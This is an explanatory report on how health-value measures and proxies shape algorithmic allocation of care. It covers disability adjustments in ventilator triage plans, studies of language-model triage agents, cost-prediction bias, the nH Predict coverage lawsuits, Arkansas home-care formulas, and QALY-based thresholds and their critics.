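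To prevent this, the October plan told triage teams not to count impairments that a patient had before the current illness, unless they directly and substantially affected the chance of surviving it. HHS's 2022 guidance requires a similar adjustment, with cerebral palsy as its example. Under the guidance, hospitals may also have to give some disabled patients extra time on a ventilator before judging whether the treatment is working.

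Massachusetts also corrected SOFA scores for chronic kidney disease. SOFA gives up to four points for a high level of creatinine, a waste product the kidneys remove, but the October plan allowed no more than two for patients known to have the disease. The limit would lower a SOFA total of 11 that included four points for creatinine to 9, and the triage score from 3 to 2. The department introduced the limit because people of colour are more likely to have chronic kidney disease and COVID-19 had already affected them disproportionately. The limit applied to everyone with the disease, so it could also understate the danger to a patient whose kidneys had suddenly become much worse.

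These corrections depend on staff noticing that they apply. Snyder welcomes them as a first step but points out that they make an algorithm less useful, since doctors use a score partly because they have little time to think through each case. Snyder asks how a hurried clinician would score the movement of a patient with complete paraplegia.

### Which plans did hospitals use?

A published plan is not evidence that anyone lost a ventilator because of it. Massachusetts reserved its plan for when no acceptable alternative remained, and Utah's governor, Gary Herbert, did not expect to use the state's standards. Snyder reports that Alaska and Idaho did put crisis standards into effect, but that does not establish whether staff refused any particular patient treatment or how many patients they ranked.

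Disabled patients could also lose access to care even where no formal scoring system was used. NPR reported that disabled people in Oregon were denied ventilators and other care during the pandemic. If doctors made those decisions without a score, rewriting one would not have prevented them.

The plans also left much of the work to people. In Massachusetts, staff used computers to record priority levels and available equipment, but a triage officer other than the patient's own doctor assigned the score. The October plan warned that taking data directly from electronic records could reveal a patient's race or disability to officers, and called for training to keep such details out of the calculation.

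Under the April plan, patients could appeal a first triage decision only if the officer had calculated the score wrongly. A committee could hear appeals against the withdrawal of a ventilator, but not objections to the scoring system. A later Arizona law lets patients and their families appeal "any triage decision", and gave the health department 60 days from 29 September 2021 to bring its plans into line.

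### What would a learned triage policy maximise?

A designer could replace the points with reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out decisions, usually in a simulation, and learns which ones earn the most reward over time. The objective is then the reward, which can count either lives or life-years.

Suppose a hospital has one ventilator for the next 30 days. Patient H would need it the whole time, with a 0.8 chance of survival and 40 more years to live if they survive. Three other patients will arrive one after another. Each would need it for ten days, with a 0.5 chance of survival and 10 more years to live if they survive.

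| Reward | Give the ventilator to H | Keep it for the other three |
|---|---|---|
| One point per survivor | 0.8 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| One point per life-year | 0.8 × 40 = 32 | 3 × 0.5 × 10 = 15 |

Software trained to save lives would learn to refuse H, even though H has the best chance of survival and the designer never wrote a rule against long stays. If H needs more time because of a disability, the result conflicts with OCR's position that hospitals should not give disabled patients lower priority because they use more resources. The designer could prevent the software from using patients' expected time on a ventilator, but in this example that would save fewer lives.

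### Language models as triage officers

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate how to allocate a hospital's resources over three rounds. Each case had eight invented patients and a limited supply of intensive care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and operations. The first agent received documents on one of six ethical theories. Its opponent either had no ethical instructions or had been told to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater clinical need. They ran 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 sets of patients, six theories and two kinds of opponent. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two older open-weight models.

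The study's utilitarian measure is called expected survival gain:

Expected survival gain = sum over all patients of (chance of survival × share of needs met)

Despite its name, it doesn't measure years of life or a gain. A child of 6 counts the same as a person of 83 with the same chance of survival, and the formula doesn't subtract the patient's chance of survival without treatment, as a measure of gain would. It also treats all needs as equally important. A patient with respiratory failure and a 0.8 chance of survival might need an intensive care bed, a ventilator, medicine and nursing. If the patient receives everything except the ventilator, the formula gives 0.8 × ¾ = 0.6, although the patient would probably die without it. Any amount of a resource counts as meeting the need, so one hour of nursing counts as much as forty.

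Other measures assess how fairly the agents divided the resources, including the share of needs met for the worst-off patient and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The table gives average results for the first agent when its opponent had no ethical instructions.

| Theory given to the first agent | Expected survival gain | Share of needs met for the worst-off patient |
|---|---|---|
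| Utilitarian (maximise total benefit) | 5.17 | 0.50 |
| Egalitarian (reduce inequality) | 5.11 | 0.67 |
| Rawlsian (help the worst-off) | 4.94 | 0.67 |
| Prioritarian (give extra weight to the disadvantaged) | 5.54 | 0.74 |
| Care ethics (attend to vulnerability) | 5.40 | 0.70 |

The prioritarian agent achieved a higher total benefit than the utilitarian agent and did better for the worst-off patient than the Rawlsian agent. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models already lean towards prioritarian views. The agents may also have been poor at finding the best allocation, which an ordinary optimisation program could have calculated from the formula.

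The survival figures are also too high for the method described. The researchers say they drew each patient's chance of survival evenly from between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. With eight patients, the average expected survival gain should therefore be no more than about 4, even if every patient received everything they needed. All the reported averages are higher. Either the survival chances or the formula must have differed from the description, so the figures cannot be read as expected numbers of survivors.

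Chaki and colleagues argue that debate can moderate a biased agent. But when a Rawlsian agent debated a biased one, the Rawlsian agent's allocation met 59% of the worst-off patient's needs on average, while the biased agent's met only 6%. A hospital would still need someone to choose between the two allocations.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied language models' values more directly. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes and used the answers to estimate how much each model valued each one. They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The comparison is between lives rather than years of life, and the value of a life depends on nationality. Massachusetts, by contrast, told its triage officers to ignore ethnicity and immigration status.

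Such exchange rates may depend on how researchers ask the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that language models' answers to surveys about cultural values changed with the survey's format. A model that favours one nationality in a series of forced choices might therefore rank patients differently when given their medical records. *Utility Engineering* and the triage debates both used hypothetical cases, so neither shows how a model would affect real patients' care.

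## What do care-management and coverage algorithms use in place of health value?

The best-documented systems that American insurers and hospitals use to manage care predict how much a patient will cost, how many days they will spend in a nursing facility, or how many hours of help similar people use. Each prediction is a proxy, usually for medical need. None of these systems calculates QALYs or estimates how much longer or better a patient would live because of the care.

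An algorithm that uses a proxy still ranks people. A hospital that offers extra nursing to the patients with the highest predicted costs puts expensive patients first, even if nobody there would defend that as a principle.

### Predicted cost in place of need

Care-management programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find candidates. Outsiders can rarely inspect these products, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to the inputs and scores of a widely used one, along with patients' later health records. By industry estimates at the time, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

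The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. The system prompted primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

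The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill they were. Because everyone in the study had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for the gap, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

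Two patients might have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. One sees specialists regularly, and their care will cost $12,000 next year. The other can't take time off work for appointments, and their care will cost $9,000. The software ranks the first patient higher because their care will cost more, although a nurse who arranged appointments might help the second patient more.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

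### Changing what the model predicts

The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
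| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. This group accounted for about a quarter less spending and about 40% more chronic illness than the group selected by predicted total cost. A designer looking only at overall accuracy could have justified predicting any of the three outcomes.

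The 26.7% is still well below the 46.5% in the earlier simulation. One likely reason is that the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the software had produced its score, while a real model has to predict them.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised their share to 26.9%.

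The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index combining predicted health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The change was experimental, and the researchers hoped to include it in a later version of the product.

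The study describes software from the 2010s, and researchers have since developed more direct tests of whether a ranking is fair. In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) pair a person from one group with a person from another and check how often the model gives the higher risk to the one who has the medical event first. Suppose the model is right in 80% of pairs when the person from group A has the event first, but only 60% when the person from group B does. Patients from group B who need help soon will then too often rank below patients from group A who need it later. Testing the ranking only within each group could miss this.

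Another approach corrects the allocation after the prediction. Wang and Chen warn that if a model underestimates how much a disadvantaged group benefits, a rule that equalises predicted benefit can give that group more than its true benefit justifies. They therefore train the model for fairness in both the predictions and the final allocation.

Both methods compare predictions with a recorded outcome, so they depend on someone choosing the right outcome first. The 2019 software would have passed many such tests if the recorded outcome had been spending.

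Even a count of chronic conditions measures how ill patients are, not how much they would benefit from care management. The patients with the greatest needs don't always gain the most, although health systems assume they do. A care-management nurse may be able to change little for a very ill, expensive patient on dialysis, while someone with fewer conditions but badly controlled diabetes might gain far more. To rank patients by QALYs gained, the designer would have to estimate the programme's effect on each patient, which is much harder than predicting next year's bills.

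### Predicted days in a nursing facility

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that provides the benefits of Medicare, the US public programme mainly for people aged 65 or over. Some members need daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. Since July 2019, naviHealth has managed this care for UnitedHealth's plans, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in 2020.

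naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* explains that it matches a patient with similar people in millions of medical records and predicts what care the patient will need and for how long. A court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), lists its estimates. They include the length of the stay, the amount of therapy, the patient's likely gains in physical function, the chance of returning to hospital, and the help the patient will need after discharge. Gains in function come closest to a measure of health benefit, but the lawsuits are mainly about the length of the stay.

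How staff use that estimate matters more than its average accuracy. Suppose nine similar patients stayed 8, 10, 12, 14, 17, 20, 24, 30 and 45 days, and each left as soon as it was safe. The median is 17 days and the mean is 20. If an insurer stopped paying at the median, it would end coverage too early for four patients. If it stopped at the mean, it would do so for three. Some past stays may also have ended because insurers stopped paying, in which case the estimate would carry old coverage decisions forward, much as past spending did in the care-management software.

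Under its own test, which doesn't involve an average, Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled care every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient there.

UnitedHealth says that staff use nH Predict for planning. About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. They use the tool to arrange support at home and to help choose when to review whether a stay is still necessary. If a coordinator cannot approve more days, one of about 122 physician medical directors decides. The company says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. It also says that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using the tool in pre-admission reviews.

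The plaintiffs in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a proposed class action that began in November 2023, say that nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment. They allege that staff had to follow the tool's rigid criteria or risk losing their jobs, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The company denied "any use of nH Predict", according to the same opinion, but it may have meant only in coverage decisions, since the 2026 filing describes how coordinators use the tool.

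Reporters at STAT, a health news site, found evidence closer to the plaintiffs' account. According to the Online Journalism Awards page on their investigation, naviHealth had an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and employees risked being fired if they did not keep close to the predictions. For an average predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. An overall target would let one patient stay longer if others left early, but it would still give staff a reason to treat the forecast as a limit. The reporters, Ross and Herman, describe patients as "neither aware of the algorithms, nor able to question their calculations".

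KFF Health News reports that patients and providers in several states noticed coverage ending on the discharge date the tool had predicted. Both sides' accounts could explain this. A physician might follow the forecast, or a coordinator might schedule a review for the predicted date and the physician might then decide independently to end coverage. Even in the second case, the forecast affects when the patient is at risk of losing coverage.

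### How strong is the evidence that the tool caused denials?

The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. If true, this would be strong evidence that many of those denials were wrong. It would not give the error rate for all denials, because few patients appeal and those with the best cases may be the most likely to do so.

Denials rose after UnitedHealth began working with naviHealth. A Senate investigation, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). Axios (2024) reports that the investigation also found that denials of prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before care begins, rose each year as the company introduced automated processes.

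This timing does not isolate the effect of nH Predict, because naviHealth also brought its own reviewers and procedures. The tool is mainly used to review stays that have already begun, whereas the Axios figures cover approval beforehand. Better evidence would be records of how often physicians ended coverage on the predicted date and how often they allowed more days.

In July 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana after new federal inspector general reports on insurers' refusals of this kind of care. The letter to UnitedHealthcare (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026) says that documents from the subcommittee's earlier inquiry indicated that insurers had looked for ways to deny more of this expensive care.

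### What the courts have decided

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim allowed two of the plaintiffs' seven claims to continue: breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. He dismissed the other five because federal Medicare law overrides them. The ruling does not confirm the plaintiffs' factual allegations, because the judge had to assume they were true at that stage.

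UnitedHealth had argued that the plaintiffs should first complete Medicare's four levels of appeal. The judge excused them for two reasons. First, patients who lose coverage may have to go without care while they wait, and some allegedly became sicker or died. Second, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process, which would make it almost impossible for anyone to finish.

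The remaining claims are about who made the decisions. UnitedHealth told members in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make them, and the court will ask whether the company kept that promise. The court does not need to decide how many days of care each patient should have had. UnitedHealth could therefore win if physicians made the decisions and lose if software did, regardless of how good the physicians' decisions or the software's forecasts were.

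The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over documents on any savings it expected when it bought naviHealth. It does not have to disclose the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, so the case may end without the public learning exactly how the tool calculates the length of a stay.

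The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) sets out one way to measure the harm, by how much members overpaid for plans that promised review by clinicians. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to respond by adding a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

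A trial is at least a year away. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. These dates may be pushed back, because at the September hearing the court moved one deadline for expert evidence and told the parties to propose changes to the others.

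Humana faces a similar lawsuit over the same tool. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed only part of it in August 2025 (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025). It reasoned that the plaintiffs could prove their contract claims without showing that Humana should have paid for more care, because they say they paid for an individual assessment and did not get one. The Minnesota court took the view that such claims do depend on a denial of benefits, but it also let the contract claims proceed.

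### Home-care hours in Arkansas

An earlier dispute in Arkansas was about hours of help at home. In 2016, the state changed how it set those hours for disabled and older people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had set the hours using their own judgment. Under the new system, a nurse completed a standard assessment, and a formula assigned the person to one of a fixed set of groups, each with its own number of weekly hours.

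The groups came from a classification called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people by how much care similar people use. It does not estimate how another hour of care would affect someone's health, or whether they could get out of bed without it. Because the groups are fixed, one changed answer can also sharply reduce a person's care. If neighbouring groups receive 20 and 32 hours a week, a person moved to the lower group would lose 12 hours.

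People who lost hours of care sued. In 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from applying the formula to the plaintiffs, and in 2018 a trial judge struck down the rule because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. As in the Minnesota case, the courts ruled on procedure and did not decide how much care was enough. Arkansas has since replaced the formula.

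### Setting an alert by net monetary benefit

A designer can instead value health directly. Many hospital alerts go off when a patient's predicted risk passes a cut-off, and the hospital can set the cut-off at the risk level where acting on the alert becomes worth the cost.

Take an invented programme to prevent serious falls, which costs £300 per patient. A fall costs a patient 0.2 QALYs on average, and the programme prevents one fall in four. It therefore saves 0.05 QALYs, on average, in a patient who would otherwise fall, and nothing in a patient who would not. For each patient who receives it:

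Expected net monetary benefit = (risk × QALYs saved × threshold) − cost

The programme is worth providing when this figure is above zero, which gives the cut-off:

Cut-off risk = cost ÷ (QALYs saved × threshold)

At a cost-effectiveness threshold of £20,000 per QALY, the cut-off is 300 ÷ (0.05 × 20,000) = 30%. At £25,000, now the lower end of NICE's standard range, it falls to 24%.

Now suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients. The model gives 150 of them a 40% risk, 250 a 27% risk and 600 a 10% risk. The higher threshold adds the middle group:

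| Threshold per QALY | Cut-off | Patients who receive the programme | Cost | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 30% | 150 | £45,000 | 3.0 |
| £25,000 | 24% | 400 | £120,000 | 6.4 |

The extra 250 patients cost £75,000 and gain about 3.4 QALYs, or roughly £22,200 per QALY. This is too expensive at the lower threshold but acceptable at the higher one.

The same formula can include other consequences. If the programme also saves the hospital £500, on average, for each patient who would otherwise have fallen, the cut-off at £20,000 drops from 30% to 20%. If instead it disturbs everyone's sleep, and each person loses 0.002 QALYs as a result, the cut-off rises to 34%.

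The calculation also works in reverse, so anyone who knows the cost and effect of a programme can find the value of a QALY that a cut-off implies:

Implied threshold = cost ÷ (cut-off × QALYs saved)

A hospital that picks a 50% cutoff because it seems natural implicitly values a QALY at only £12,000. A 15% cutoff implies a value of £40,000.

Analysts often use a statistical rule instead, choosing the cut-off that maximises sensitivity (the share of patients with the event whom the model flags) plus specificity (the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag). If the predicted risks are accurate, this cut-off equals the average risk in the population. In the example, the average is 18.75%, which implies £32,000 per QALY. On a ward with an average risk of 5%, the same rule would imply £120,000 per QALY for the same programme. The rule does not use a value of health, but it implies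 one that changes with how common falls are.

An explicit threshold can't correct a bad forecast. If the model estimates a 30% risk for patients whose true risk is 20%, treating each of them loses £100 in net monetary benefit at the £20,000 threshold. Biased records can also make the model underestimate risk. If nurses miss more falls among patients who have trouble communicating, the model might estimate a 24% risk for people whose true risk is 32%, and the 30% cut-off would exclude them.

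Malawi and Kyrgyzstan use explicit thresholds of $61 and $100 per DALY averted, respectively, but these apply to whole services. A patient-level alert also needs an accurate forecast for each person.

### Would an explicit value be better for patients?

A coverage rule based on cost per QALY would be easier to challenge than one based on predicted length of stay, but not necessarily more generous. Suppose an extra week in a nursing facility costs $3,500 and would gain a patient 0.02 QALYs. A payer with a threshold of $100,000 per QALY would refuse it, because it costs $175,000 per QALY. The patient's doctor could argue that the week would prevent a return to hospital and gain 0.04 QALYs, which would lower the ratio to $87,500. Patient groups could argue that the threshold is too low. When an insurer relies on a predicted stay of 17 days, there is no estimate of benefit to dispute.

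The QALY calculation would not, however, determine whether a patient legally qualifies for Medicare coverage. A patient who needs daily skilled care in a facility can meet the coverage conditions even if another week there appears to add few QALYs for its cost.

Proxies are also practical because insurers already record spending and length of stay for every member, while evidence on how many QALYs a programme gains may be weak or missing. A designer without a good estimate of benefit may do better to predict a direct measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, than to invent a precise QALY figure.

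People outside the design team can challenge the choice behind an explicit threshold only if the hospital publishes the threshold, the cost of the programme and the benefit the hospital assumed.

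## Do these measures discriminate against disabled people?

QALYs give less credit for extending a disabled person's life than for extending a non-disabled person's life by the same number of years. Disability advocates and some philosophers call this discrimination, while others think it follows reasonably from valuing better health. Two other complaints are often confused with this one. One is that the quality weights come largely from people without the disability, who tend to rate it worse than people who have it. The other is about survival forecasts and applies even to software without quality weights, such as the UK liver score.

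### Ten more years for two patients

Two hypothetical patients will both die soon without a treatment and live ten more years with it. One has a permanent disability that the treatment does not affect, and her health has a quality weight of 0.5. The other is in average health for an adult, which has a weight of 0.85.

Disabled patient: 10 × 0.5 = 5 QALYs

Non-disabled patient: 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 QALYs

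Software that ranked patients by QALYs gained would treat the non-disabled patient first. The disabled patient would have to gain more than 17 years to rank above a non-disabled patient gaining ten.

The gap can matter even when patients aren't competing for the treatment. If the treatment costs £200,000, that is £40,000 per QALY for patients like the first and about £23,500 per QALY for patients like the second. A payer with a threshold of £30,000 per QALY would fund it only for the second group.

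DALYs can produce the same gap. If the disability weight is 0.4, saving the disabled patient averts ten years of life lost but adds ten years lived with disability, which count as 4 DALYs, so the net gain is 6 DALYs averted. An analyst who counted only the years of life lost would credit both patients with ten. An agency that uses one VSL for everyone avoids the gap, unless it converts the VSL into a value per QALY. At the US health department's $726,000 per QALY, the ten years would be worth about $3.6 million for the disabled patient and $6.2 million for the other.

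### Harris and his critics

The British philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy" in a 1987 article, *QALYfying the value of life*. A person has already had the misfortune of becoming disabled or ill, and the QALY then makes that misfortune a reason not to save their life.

Harris accepted that people prefer good health. Someone might choose one healthy year over three years in discomfort. But a person who makes that choice about their own future need not agree that a stranger's healthy year should come before their own three years. The time trade-off interviews behind many quality weights have this limit, because respondents compare lives they might lead themselves rather than choosing which of two people should live.

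Harris believed that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to be saved, whatever the quality or expected length of their life. A hospital that accepted this view would have to give up quality weights, and it could not rank patients by life-years gained either.

Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 1995. They accepted that QALYs give disabled people lower priority for life-saving treatment but denied that this was unfair. Their main argument used the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose a rule without knowing whom they will turn out to be. With an equal chance of being either of the two patients above, and only one treatment available, a person could expect:

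QALY ranking: ½ × 8.5 = 4.25 QALYs

Coin toss: (¼ × 8.5) + (¼ × 5) = 3.4 QALYs

A self-interested person who wanted as much healthy life as possible would choose the QALY ranking. Harris answered that a self-interested person would allocate at random if they had no better than a 50% chance of being saved. In this example, the chance of survival is 50% under both rules, so someone who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer the ranking. McKie and colleagues replied in 1996 that a rational person could still consistently choose to maximise QALYs.

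The veil argument shows that the QALY ranking can be a good bet for someone who does not know whether they are disabled. Real patients do know, and the losses do not fall on them at random. The disabled patient always dies under the ranking, whereas a coin toss would give each of the two patients an even chance of survival.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most people's intuitions about a coin toss depend on how unequal the benefits are. If one patient would live a few weeks and the other several decades, few would insist on equal chances, but preferring one patient because of a slight difference in quality of life seems arbitrary. Some egalitarians therefore propose a lottery with unequal odds. If the odds were proportional to the QALYs gained, the disabled patient would have a 37% chance of treatment (5 ÷ 13.5) and the other patient 63%. The philosopher Paul Menzel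 objects, much as Harris does, that the person with the serious condition has already lost one lottery, so there is no reason to hold another.

### When low weights help disabled patients

A low quality weight leaves more room for improvement. Raising the disabled patient's weight from 0.5 to 0.85 for ten years would gain 3.5 QALYs, while a treatment that didn't extend the other patient's life could gain them at most 1.5 over the same period. A measure that counted only life-years would assign no value to either treatment, so a payer using it would have no reason to fund pain relief or rehabilitation, which many disabled people need more than most people do.

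The kidney score that US planners proposed in 2008 gave a lower weight to time on dialysis, which raised the priority of people who faced many years of it.

This is a good argument against ignoring quality of life altogether, but it does not answer Harris. The extra credit goes to treatments that reduce the disability. It does not help a wheelchair user who needs chemotherapy, because chemotherapy will not change their ability to walk.

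Ignoring disability can also harm disabled people. If a disability makes a treatment ineffective or dangerous, a rule that ignores it would waste the treatment and might injure the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the dilemma is unresolved, because cost-effectiveness analysis systematically disadvantages disabled people, but refusing ever to consider disability would be irrational and unfair to everyone.

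### Whose view of life with a disability?

Quality weights usually come from the general public, so a wheelchair user who enjoys life and reports being unable to walk gets a weight that reflects how other people imagine being unable to walk.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is some evidence that the public and health professionals systematically rate the quality of life of people with impairments lower than those people rate it themselves. Researchers call the high ratings many disabled people give their own lives the "disability paradox".

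Who supplies the weight can decide the outcome. Suppose people with the disability in the example would rate it at 0.8 instead of 0.5:

| | Public's weight (0.5) | Patients' weight (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs from ten more years with the disability | 5 | 8 |
| QALYs from removing the disability for ten years | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost per QALY of removing it, at £70,000 per patient | £20,000 | £140,000 |

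If the weights come from patients, saving the disabled patient is worth almost as much as saving the other patient, but treating the disability no longer looks worth the money. Disabled people who need life-saving care would gain from using these weights, while those who want their condition treated would lose.

Some philosophers and economists defend the public's weights by arguing that patients adapt. After a serious injury, people lower their expectations, take up new activities and come to value what they can still do. Their high ratings may then hide a loss of health and a need for help. The philosopher Dan Brock argued that people living with a disability are not necessarily the best judges of its objective burdens.

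Adaptation does not make the public's ratings correct, however. If people come to live well with a disability, a healthy respondent who imagines only the first weeks after an accident misjudges the following thirty years. Prejudice may also lower the public's ratings. The dispute is partly about what a weight should measure, since a person can be very satisfied with life and still have fewer opportunities than they would have had without the disability.

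Some of those lost opportunities have mainly social causes. Disabled people have low rates of employment and education partly because of stigma and inaccessible workplaces and schools. Respondents who take this into account will give life with the disability a lower quality weight. A ranking by QALYs will then give a wheelchair user lower priority for life-saving treatment partly because other people have failed to make buildings accessible.

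### Scores without quality weights

Better quality-of-life weights would not help a patient whose disability shortens their predicted survival. If the disabled patient in the example would live six years after treatment instead of ten, a ranking by life-years gained alone, with no adjustment for quality of life, would still put them below the other patient, who would gain ten.

The effect depends on how the score uses the forecasts. A score that stopped counting at five years would count five years for both patients. A score that subtracts expected survival without treatment from expected survival with it, as the UK liver score does, can favour a patient with a disability. For example, if one patient is expected to live 600 days without a transplant and 1,600 with one, the gain is 1,000 days. A second patient, whose disability shortens those figures to 300 and 1,400, gains 1,100 days and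 ranks first.

Costs can also put disabled patients at a disadvantage. If a disability means a longer hospital stay, the same ten years of life might cost £260,000 instead of £200,000, or £26,000 per life-year instead of £20,000. In care-management software that ranks patients by predicted spending, the higher cost would instead move the disabled patient up.

Designers can check a forecast against what happens to patients, which they cannot do with a quality weight. If software predicts that patients with a certain condition will live six years and they live nine, the designer can correct the model. But no later observation could show that the right weight for being unable to walk is 0.5 rather than 0.7.

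Past survival may be a poor guide to a patient's prognosis if doctors used to withhold treatment from people with the same condition. A model trained on their early deaths would predict short survival for similar patients, and the resulting low scores would make it harder for them to get treatment. Checking the predictions against outcomes might not reveal the problem, because patients who still went untreated would still die early.

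Even a perfectly accurate forecast would give some disabled patients lower scores. Harris raised the wider question of whether it is fair to count years at all. During the pandemic, complaints about ventilator plans led US officials to oppose using long-term forecasts in triage, but organ allocation still uses them.

### Counting added years equally

The equal value of life years gained (evLYG) is a modified QALY designed to deal with double jeopardy. The National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency that opposes the use of QALYs in public programmes, lists it among alternatives to the QALY. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, reports the evLYG alongside the QALY.

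The calculation separates added years from the years a patient would have lived anyway:

evLYG = (added years × one weight for everyone) + (years the patient would have lived anyway × change in quality weight)

The common weight is about 0.85, the average for the US population. The table applies this weight to the same two patients, then to two other treatments for the disability.

| Treatment | QALYs gained | evLYG |
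|---|---|---|
| Ten more years for the disabled patient | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 |
| Ten more years for the non-disabled patient | 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 | 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 |
| Ten more years for the disabled patient, with the disability removed | 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 | 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 |
| Disability removed, for someone who would live ten years anyway | 10 × 0.35 = 3.5 | 10 × 0.35 = 3.5 |

In the first two rows, both patients now get 8.5, so the disability no longer lowers the value of saving a life. Treatments that only improve quality of life still get full credit.

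The drawback, shown in the third row, is that a treatment that saves the disabled patient and also removes the disability scores the same as one that only saves the patient. The manufacturer would get no credit for ten years of better health, which would have benefited disabled patients.

The total also depends on the order in which treatments arrive. If the first drug gives the patient ten more years, it scores 8.5. Once that drug is standard care, the patient would live those ten years anyway, so a second drug that removes the disability scores another 3.5. Together the two drugs score 12, but a single drug that did both would score only 8.5.

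Patients may also disagree with the ranking. Nine years in average health score 9 × 0.85 = 7.65, less than the 8.5 for ten years with the disability. Someone who accepted the weight of 0.5 for the disability would much prefer the nine years. QALYs also rank them higher, because ten years with the disability score only 10 × 0.5 = 5.

The evLYG does not adjust for shorter survival forecasts. If the disabled patient would gain only six years and the other patient ten, they score 5.1 and 8.5 respectively. The measure also still uses the public's weights to value improvements in health.

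The Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC), an American advocacy coalition, objects to replacing the QALY with any other single number. PIPC (2026) repeats the National Council on Disability's argument that using QALYs in public programmes would conflict with US civil rights policy. In a separate critique, PIPC argues that every measure favours some conditions over others. The way the evLYG treats added years supports that point, but decision-makers who refused to use any measure would still have to make the same choices, without an explicit reason for them.

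### The limits on QALYs in Medicare

US courts were slow to treat rationing policies as discrimination because they accepted that any health system has to set priorities. But in 1992 federal officials rejected Oregon's plan to ration Medicaid because of how it treated disabled people, and in 2010 Congress included limits on QALYs in the Affordable Care Act.

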